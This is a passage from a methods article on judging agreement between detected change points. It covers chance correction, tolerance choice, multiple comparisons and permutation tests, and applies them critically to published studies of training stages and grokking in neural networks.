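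Boundary similarity fixes the observed agreement but not the chance term. *Automatically Segmenting Oral History Transcripts* (2015) reports that agreement between annotators was 0.27 both before and after the correction, and concludes that chance agreement was low. However, the study gave partial credit to boundaries up to eight sentences apart. The standard chance term covers only boundaries at exactly the same place, so it would have been small whatever tolerance the study used. In the worked pair, a random boundary has a 3% chance of landing exactly on one of A's boundaries, but a 33% chance of landing within five checkpoints of one.

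The same thing happens in *Developing a Guideline for the Labovian-Structural Analysis of Oral Narratives in Japanese* (2026), where agreement on dividing stories into clauses is 0.80 with and without the correction. That study also uses random segmentations with as many boundaries as the average human one. Scoring random segmentations in the same way as the real ones gives a better estimate of the score expected by chance than multiplying boundary frequencies does, because it accounts for the tolerance.

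### Choosing the tolerance and settings after seeing the scores

Corrected scores and p-values assume that the researcher made all choices before seeing the results. On the worked pair, the probability under independent placement falls from 0.297 at M = 5 to 0.044 at M = 6, so a researcher who tried both and reported only the second would call the agreement significant.

Changing a detector's settings can have a similar effect. Suppose a slightly higher penalty makes detector B drop its boundary at 91. At M = 6, all three remaining boundaries match A's, so F1 is 1, and the probability of this happening by chance is 0.014. Each change looks reasonable by itself, but together they turn an unremarkable result into perfect agreement.

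The benchmark of van den Burg and Williams shows how much settings can matter. The table compares the average F1 on series with one variable at the default settings and at the best settings for each series:

| Detector | Settings tried | F1 at default settings | F1 at best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet, a forecasting method | 2 | 0.472 | 0.502 |
| Wild binary segmentation | 12 | 0.365 | 0.482 |
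| Bayesian online detection | 500 | 0.662 | 0.886 |
| RFPOP, a penalised detector that resists outliers | 2,424 | 0.476 | 0.870 |

Part of these gains is real, because the default settings may not suit some series. Another part comes from having many chances to match the annotations, and the benchmark does not separate the two. The baseline that never reports a change stays at 0.645 because it has no settings to try. A fairer comparison for the Bayesian detector's 0.886 would be the best score among 500 random boundary sets for each series. Van den Burg and Williams warn that the scores at the best settings aren't realistic.

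Training runs have no annotations, so a researcher may be tempted to adjust two detectors until they agree with each other. This is riskier than tuning to human annotations, which at least contain independent information about the changes. For example, two detectors with very high penalties would both return no boundaries, and they would agree perfectly under the benchmark's convention of adding a trivial boundary to every set.

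### The best of many random attempts

Repeated attempts can greatly raise a score, as research on anomaly detection (the search for unusual stretches in a series) has shown. Many studies used a rule called point adjustment, which counts a whole anomaly as found if the detector flags any point in it. According to Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 that random scores could match the best detectors under this rule. In Lyu's own check on synthetic data, random scores reached an F1 of 0.891. Random scores do well when anomalies are long because a random detector has many chances to flag at least one point in each.

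Researchers then introduced stricter scores, and Lyu tested whether detectors with no skill could still do well on them. For each of 250 series, Lyu generated 41 meaningless outputs, such as random noise and random walks, and kept the best of N attempts. For three of the scores, the table gives the share of series on which the best attempt scored at least 90% as high as the best of six real detectors.

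| Score | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1, which rewards closeness in time | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| VUS-ROC, based on how anomalous points rank against normal ones | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| VUS-PR, based on precision and recall | 2% | 5% | 8% |

Selecting the best of several random attempts raises a score most when single attempts already score well or vary widely. A typical random attempt has an affiliation F1 of 0.68, so a slightly lucky one can score close to a real detector. VUS-ROC varies a lot between random attempts because each series has only one anomaly. VUS-PR stays close to the share of anomalous points, typically 0.34%, so selection raises it very little.

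The pattern was less clear on other data. In one collection, random attempts rarely caught up on any of these scores because the real detectors did very well. In another, random attempts caught up on a quarter of the series at N = 41, even when scored with VUS-PR. Lyu recommends reporting single-run scores, or at least stating how many attempts were made to get the reported score.

For boundary sets, the tolerance has a similar effect. A set of four random boundaries matches all three of A's boundaries with a probability of 0.003 at M = 2, 0.027 at M = 5 and 0.156 at M = 10. To have an even chance of at least one such match, a researcher would need about 240 random sets at M = 2, 25 at M = 5 and only four or five at M = 10. Different settings of one detector usually return similar boundaries, so trying 25 settings gives fewer independent chances of a match than drawing 25 random sets, but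 a wider tolerance still makes a chance match more likely in any search.

### Accounting for the search

The simplest remedy is to fix the score, the tolerance, the null model and the detector settings before comparing the boundaries. The researcher can choose each detector's settings without looking at the other detector's results, for example by checking that its boundaries stay in place when the test data change. Later changes are still useful for exploration if the report lists them.

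With several runs, the researcher can also tune on some and test on the rest. For example, they could choose the penalties and the tolerance using five runs, then report the score from five others. The two groups must be independent, so they should not share a data order.

When there are too few runs to split, a permutation test can include the search itself:

1. List every combination of settings and tolerance that the researcher tried or would have tried.
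2. Score all of them on the real data and keep the best score.
3. Rearrange the data under the null model, score the same combinations again, and keep the best score from that rearrangement.
4. Repeat step 3 many times and compute the p-value from the share of rearrangements whose best score is at least as high as the real one.

In a maximum-statistic permutation test, each rearrangement of the data has as many chances to score well as the real data had, so a wider search also raises the scores that the real result must exceed.

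The detectors often need to run only once per setting. To test a circular shift, the researcher can shift all of detector B's candidate boundary sets by the same amount, which preserves how similar they are to one another. To pair detectors across runs, the researcher can store the boundary sets for every setting and run, then choose the best setting again for each reassignment. Choosing the setting on the real pairing and keeping it for all the others would bias the comparison in favor of the real pairing.

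F1 never falls as M grows, so raw F1 values are a poor basis for comparing tolerances. It is better to convert each score into a p-value at its own tolerance and keep the smallest. For the worked pair, the smallest p-value under independent placement is 0.044, at M = 6. Four random boundaries have a 0.067 probability of reaching a p-value that low at some tolerance, so the result is no longer significant at 0.05.

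The increase is modest because neighbouring tolerances produce nearly the same matches. Multiplying 0.044 by 11, the number of tolerances from 0 to 10, would treat them as separate attempts and give 0.48, which is far too cautious. If the search also includes the higher penalty that removes B's last boundary, the p-value rises from 0.014 to about 0.02, assuming that the penalty is equally likely to remove any of the four boundaries.

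In this example, the null model matters more than the search. Under a circular shift, the original B has a p-value of 0.25 at M = 6. Even the reduced set, which matches A perfectly, has a p-value of 5/99 = 0.051 before correcting for the search.

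## What studies of training transitions show about agreement

Studies of training transitions usually compare timings more loosely than F1 or covering would. They may report that a change in behaviour falls within a stage, or that one event comes before another, without specifying how close two boundaries must be to count as a match. The F1 scores and chance probabilities below are therefore new calculations from the studies' published numbers.

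### Changes that fall within a stage

Hoogland and colleagues (2024) used the learning coefficient to divide training into stages. They trained a language model with about three million parameters for 50,000 steps and estimated the coefficient at its checkpoints. They fitted a smooth curve to the estimates and placed a boundary wherever the curve's slope against the logarithm of the training step was zero. If the coefficient pauses partway through a rise, the slope may come close to zero without reaching it, so they also accepted the checkpoint where the slope was smallest, provided it was below a set threshold. This procedure put the model's boundaries at steps 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000.

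They acknowledge that the boundaries are sensitive to the interval between checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the threshold, and the choice between steps and their logarithm. Using the logarithm makes no difference at a peak or a trough. The slope against the logarithm is the slope against the step multiplied by the step number, so both are zero at the same point. At a pause, this multiplication increases late slopes relative to early ones. A late pause is then less likely to meet the threshold, and the smallest slope may occur at a different checkpoint.

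They next looked for changes in the network's behaviour and structure. In the first stage, the network learned to predict from bigrams (pairs of neighbouring tokens), and its predictions were closest to bigram statistics around step 900. In the second, it learned common longer sequences and began to use each token's position. The parts of the network that support induction developed over the third and fourth stages. The fifth stage showed no significant change. They concluded that the stages and these changes "roughly coincided".

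This criterion is hard to fail because the stages cover the whole run, so every change must fall in one of them. A stricter test would check whether each change starts or ends near a boundary, as the bigram score does. The empty fifth stage is also less surprising than its length suggests. It contains 66% of the training steps, so if six independent changes were placed uniformly across the steps, the probability that all of them missed it would be only 0.0015. If each change were instead equally likely to fall in any doubling of the step number from step 100 onwards, the probability would be 0.32.

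All five runs with different random seeds had the first four stages, but three of them had further divisions in the last stage. If the division adds one boundary, F1 between a run with the extra boundary and a run without it can't exceed 8/9 = 0.889. A network with one layer instead of two is harder to interpret. It also reached its best bigram score at step 900, but this was its second boundary, because the learning coefficient had already turned at about step 400. The behavioural change therefore came at the same step in both networks, but after a different number of boundaries.

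Curvature supposedly misses three of the four boundaries that the learning coefficient finds in a second transformer, which was trained for 500,000 steps to fit linear relationships from examples in its input. Those four boundaries are at steps 1,000, 40,000, 126,000 and 320,000. The curvature starts to fall at about step 20,000 and to rise again at about step 120,000. If these turning points count as boundaries, and two boundaries match when the later step is at most 1.5 times the earlier one, only 120,000 and 126,000 match, which gives a rough F1 of 2/6 = 0.333. Allowing a factor of two also matches 20,000 with 40,000 and raises F1 to 0.667.

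If a match means agreement within a factor of 1.5, two boundaries placed at random on a logarithmic scale from step 100 would produce at least one match 62% of the time. The real match is within about 5%, but a match that close would still happen by chance 9% of the time.

### Several statistics from the same text

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a network with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare one character at a time. They ran five seeds for 600 epochs and generated text at each checkpoint. They counted a generated word as correct if it occurs in the training text. They tracked the length of correct words, the number of different correct and incorrect words, and two statistics of how evenly the words were spread. They report that these measures changed together at epochs 230 to 250, while the loss curves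 stayed smooth.

They read this band off curves averaged over the five seeds instead of using a detector with a stated rule. The averages can't show whether the signals coincide within each run. They also describe the text at step 350 as corresponding precisely to the transition, although it comes 100 epochs after the band ends.

The probability that signals agree by chance depends on the tolerance. If one signal changes at epoch 240 and three independent signals are each equally likely to change at any of 600 epochs, the probability that all three change within 10 epochs of the first is (21/600)³ = 0.00004. With a tolerance of 100 epochs, it is 0.038, about 900 times as high.

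The signals are also far from independent. Hong and Hong divided the text into windows of 21 words and counted the correct and incorrect words in each to measure how evenly they were spread. Their measure, dispersion, is the variance of a count divided by its mean, which equals 1 for events that occur at random at a constant rate (a Poisson process). Early in training, dispersion was near 1 for correct words and well below 1 for incorrect ones. Later this reversed, which they interpret as a reorganisation of the network.

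The reversal can happen without any reorganisation, because a growing share of correct words is enough to make the two curves cross. Suppose each word is correct with probability q, independently of the others. The number of correct words in a 21-word window then has mean 21q and variance 21q(1 − q), so its dispersion (variance divided by mean) is 1 − q. The number of incorrect words has the same variance, because the two counts always add up to 21, but its mean is 21(1 − q), so its dispersion is q. As q rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the dispersion of the correct count falls from 0.9 to 0.2, while that of the incorrect count rises from 0.1 to 0.8.

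This simple model doesn't explain the sharp turns that Hong and Hong found. At the transition, the dispersion of correct words briefly returned to about 1, while another measure of distance from a Poisson distribution peaked. But both measures come from the same counts, so an unusual batch of generated text would affect both at once.

### Two detectors on the same curves

Manna and colleagues ran CUSUM and ruptures on the same 67 categories of sentence pairs, so differences between the boundaries come from the detectors. In their tables, ruptures places boundaries at only five different steps, between 3,450 and 9,750. CUSUM places none at those steps, so the two detectors don't agree exactly on any category. A detector that considers only every fifth checkpoint could produce so few positions.

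CUSUM and ruptures disagree more on individual categories than their average boundaries suggest. In 24 categories, the network preferred the ungrammatical sentences early and continued to do so. The average boundary for these categories is step 5,542 with CUSUM and step 6,798 with ruptures, a difference of 1,256 steps. One table lists both boundaries for 23 of the categories. Only one pair is within 2,000 steps, and the median distance is 4,550 steps.

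The next table compares the number of matches with two baselines. The first places each CUSUM boundary uniformly over the 30,800 steps. The second keeps the real CUSUM boundaries but shuffles them among the 23 categories.

| Tolerance in steps | Matches out of 23 | Expected, uniform placement | Expected, shuffled categories | p-value, shuffled categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.22 |
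| 2,000 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.49 |
| 2,500 | 4 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 0.056 |
| 5,000 | 14 | 7.3 | 10.8 | 0.041 |
| 10,000 | 21 | 12.4 | 21.0 | 1 |

At 5,000 steps, the detectors match nearly twice as often as uniform placement predicts, mostly because both tend to place boundaries early. CUSUM puts 18 of its 23 boundaries at or before step 2,300, and ruptures puts all of its boundaries in the first third of the run, so even boundaries from different categories often match. Corrected for the shuffled baseline, the score is (14 − 10.8)/(23 − 10.8) = 0.26.

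The p-value of 0.041 is weak evidence even for this modest agreement, because it is the lowest of five and the categories are not independent. All of them come from one training run, and some test nearly the same construction. For instance, two differ mainly in the distance between the related words.

Manna and colleagues chose CUSUM as their main method because it separated their groups of categories more clearly. In one group, the network started with the wrong preference and later corrected it. CUSUM's average boundary for this group is step 20,367, compared with 6,994 for ruptures. However, a category was placed in this group if its average preference was wrong in the first 30% of checkpoints and right in the last 30%, based on the same curve that CUSUM was applied to. The definition therefore partly builds in a late boundary, and the clearer separation doesn't show that CUSUM finds the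 change more accurately.

### How a threshold sets the boundary

Some studies mark a transition whenever a curve crosses a threshold, which can produce a boundary at almost every checkpoint. *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training-Time Predictor of Test Accuracy in ResNets* (Jithendrakumar, 2026) fine-tuned three image classifiers on four benchmarks, for 75 runs in total. Every five epochs, it measured how well the network's features separated the classes in each of four blocks. It counted a transition when the measurement in any block changed by more than 5% of its starting value.

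On the CIFAR-10 benchmark, the smallest network averaged 0.7 transitions per run and the largest averaged 8.7. A 50-epoch run has only about ten checks, so the largest network had a transition at nearly all of them. If two unrelated detectors each mark n of N checks, they share n²/N of them on average, which gives an F1 of n/N even with no tolerance. With 8.7 of 10 checks marked, the F1 expected by chance is 0.87.

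Jithendrakumar used the number of transitions to predict accuracy instead of comparing boundary sets. Across the CIFAR-10 runs, those with more transitions tended to have lower accuracy (correlation −0.84). Within networks of the same architecture, the correlation was 0.04, so the count mainly reflected differences between architectures.

A threshold should also exceed the values that networks reach before training. Sivasankar (2026) examined this in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, a study of grokking. A network groks when it memorises its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, learns to solve new ones. Sivasankar trained 180 small transformers on nine tasks, and all but one grokked. The signal measured how closely a network's hidden units agreed on one mathematical pattern, with 1 meaning complete agreement. A boundary was the first checkpoint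 at which this signal reached 0.5. A stricter version also required the signal to stay there for 500 steps.

Sivasankar computed the signal for Gaussian noise and for 200 untrained networks. On the task of combining rearrangements of five objects, the 95th percentile was 0.08 for noise and 0.40 for untrained networks. A threshold of 0.2 would therefore be well above the 95th percentile for noise, but many untrained networks could still exceed it. The null level from untrained networks helps to decide when a value is high, but a baseline for how often two boundaries coincide by chance requires a null model of their timing.

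The starting level can also affect which of two signals crosses first. For multiplication modulo a prime, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, Sivasankar read the same activations with the answers listed in different orders. One order sorts the non-zero answers by the power to which a fixed number must be raised to produce them, which makes the learned patterns regular waves. With a prime of 97, the 95th percentile before training was 0.24 in this order and 0.05 in the usual numerical order. It therefore had to rise by 0.26 to reach 0.5 in the power order, but by 0.45 in numerical order.

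When each order had to stay above the fixed threshold for 500 steps, the power order crossed first in 59 of 60 networks. When both orders had to rise by the same amount above their untrained levels, the power order still crossed first in at least 16 of 20 networks for each prime. The lead was therefore not just a result of using a fixed threshold, though the fixed threshold exaggerated it. A comparison of two stage detectors could run the same check by setting each detector's threshold the same amount above its untrained level.

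### One event before another

Sivasankar's signal often appeared before grokking, but memorisation came before grokking in all 179 runs that grokked, and its average lead was longer. Accepting any signal that comes before the transition effectively sets an unlimited tolerance on one side, so anything that happens early in training counts as a match. An earlier version of the paper treated such a lead as evidence that the signal detected the structure behind grokking, but Sivasankar has since withdrawn that version's causal and predictive claims.

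Sivasankar tested whether runs in which the signal appears late also grok late. Ranking the runs within each task by both times gave a pooled correlation of 0.18, with p = 0.02 from 10,000 permutations, so the relation is real but weak. The permutation test pairs the signal from one run with the grokking time of another, just as a test of boundary sets can pair detectors across runs. In eight of the nine tasks, the gap between the two events varied more from run to run than the grokking time itself, so knowing when the signal appeared did not help predict when a run would grok.

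Memorisation can't pass this test. Every run of a given task memorised its training set at the same checkpoint, so exchanging the memorisation times between runs changes nothing. Memorisation came first in every run, but its timing didn't help predict which run would grok late.

Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, found two events that move together. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 and saved a checkpoint every 250 steps for 25,000 steps. One event was the onset of grokking, the first step at which accuracy on new examples reached 95%. The other was the steepest fall in a weight matrix's effective rank, which measures how many independent directions the matrix uses.

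Every network had memorised its training examples by step 250, but the onset varied from step 6,500 to step 21,000 between runs. The steepest fall came about 900 steps after the onset. A common timetable can't explain this lag, because it stayed similar while the onset moved by 14,500 steps. The lag is between three and four checkpoints, so a tolerance of M = 3 could miss many of these pairs, while M = 5 would match them. At M = 5, a randomly placed boundary would match the onset about 11% of the time in one run and about 0.1% of the time in all three of three independent runs.

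Even a curve without a transition has a steepest fall, so Mehendale and Chopra also followed networks that memorised without grokking. The effective rank of these networks fell by 15–23%, compared with about 60% in networks that grokked. They repeated the timing analysis on 15 seeds that they trained only after defining the measure, and the result held. These controls make it unlikely that the lag comes from the steepest-fall rule or from a search over measures.

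Their second network, which is simpler and has no attention, provides weaker evidence of a connection. In all 45 runs across three tasks, the effective rank started to fall only after the onset. But on the main task the onset varied little between runs (mean step 12,633, standard deviation 297 steps), so it is hard to tell whether an earlier onset comes with an earlier fall. The fall began much later, at step 19,000 on average.

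Mehendale and Chopra separated the two events by continuing three runs from step 20,000, after the models had grokked, and changing a small constant in the optimizer. With the original value, the effective rank fell from 115.1 to 104.8 by the end. With a constant 100 times as large, it rose to 117.8. The drop in rank can therefore disappear while grokking remains, which the consistent order of the two events in the 45 runs could not have shown.

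### Alarms and known onsets

A detector designed to warn of an approaching change can raise alarms in runs where the change never comes, as Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) report in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*. They trained two-layer transformers on modular addition and recorded the probabilities that the network assigned to the right answers. In each window of training, they fitted a simple linear model to the changes in these probabilities and measured the error of the fit. The detector raised an alarm when this error exceeded ten times the run's baseline in two successive windows.

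On new seeds, the alarm came before grokking in four of the five runs that grokked, with a median lead of 1,068 steps. It also went off in six of the twelve runs that did not grok. If these ten alarms were assigned at random among the 17 runs, there would be a 28% chance that at least four of the five grokking runs had one. On another group of seeds, the same rule raised almost no alarms and detected none of the grokking runs.

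The error did distinguish grokking runs from non-grokking ones when Wang and colleagues ranked runs by its size instead of using one threshold. The grokking run ranked higher in about 93% of pairs, which would happen by chance only about 0.2% of the time. This is good evidence that the error is related to whether a run groks, but not that the alarm locates the transition, because the ranking ignores when the alarm occurs. The 95% confidence interval for the alarm's median lead is 142 to 2,426 steps, a wide range when similar runs grok at about step 3,400.

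Kakati's image encoders allow a test of whether alarms fall near the onset of a decline, and the best detectors raised a timely alarm in 9 of 26 declines. Checkpoints were ten epochs apart, so the tolerance of ten epochs on either side of the onset covers three checkpoints. Kakati scored some runs from epoch 30 to 300 (28 checkpoints) and others only to epoch 150 (13 checkpoints). One alarm at a random checkpoint would therefore be on time with probability 3/28 = 0.11 in the long runs and 3/13 = 0.23 in the short ones.

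If every run had one random alarm, an average of 2.8 to 6.0 of the 26 would be on time, depending on the mix of long and short runs. The chance of nine or more being on time would be between 0.001 and 0.12. One of the signals that reached nine had six of its on-time alarms in the short runs, where a random alarm is twice as likely to be on time.

These probabilities don't account for Kakati having tried many combinations and picked the best afterwards. There were 162 combinations, made up of 27 signals or variants, three detection methods and two ways of setting thresholds. If each had a 0.001 chance of producing such a result, 162 independent attempts would produce at least one about 15% of the time. This figure is rough because the combinations overlap and many rarely raise an alarm. Two of the other signals that reached nine also raised alarms in five to seven of the 13 runs without a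 decline.

One signal, LiDAR, measures how evenly the differences between groups of pictures spread over the network's features. Kakati first mistakenly built these groups from pictures that shared one known factor but differed in the others. With these groups, two of the methods caught 23 to 25 of the 26 declines on time and raised at most one false alarm. With the correct groups, which need no knowledge of the factors, the same methods caught at most one decline. The onsets could therefore be detected to within ten epochs, but only with information that an ordinary training run doesn't provide.
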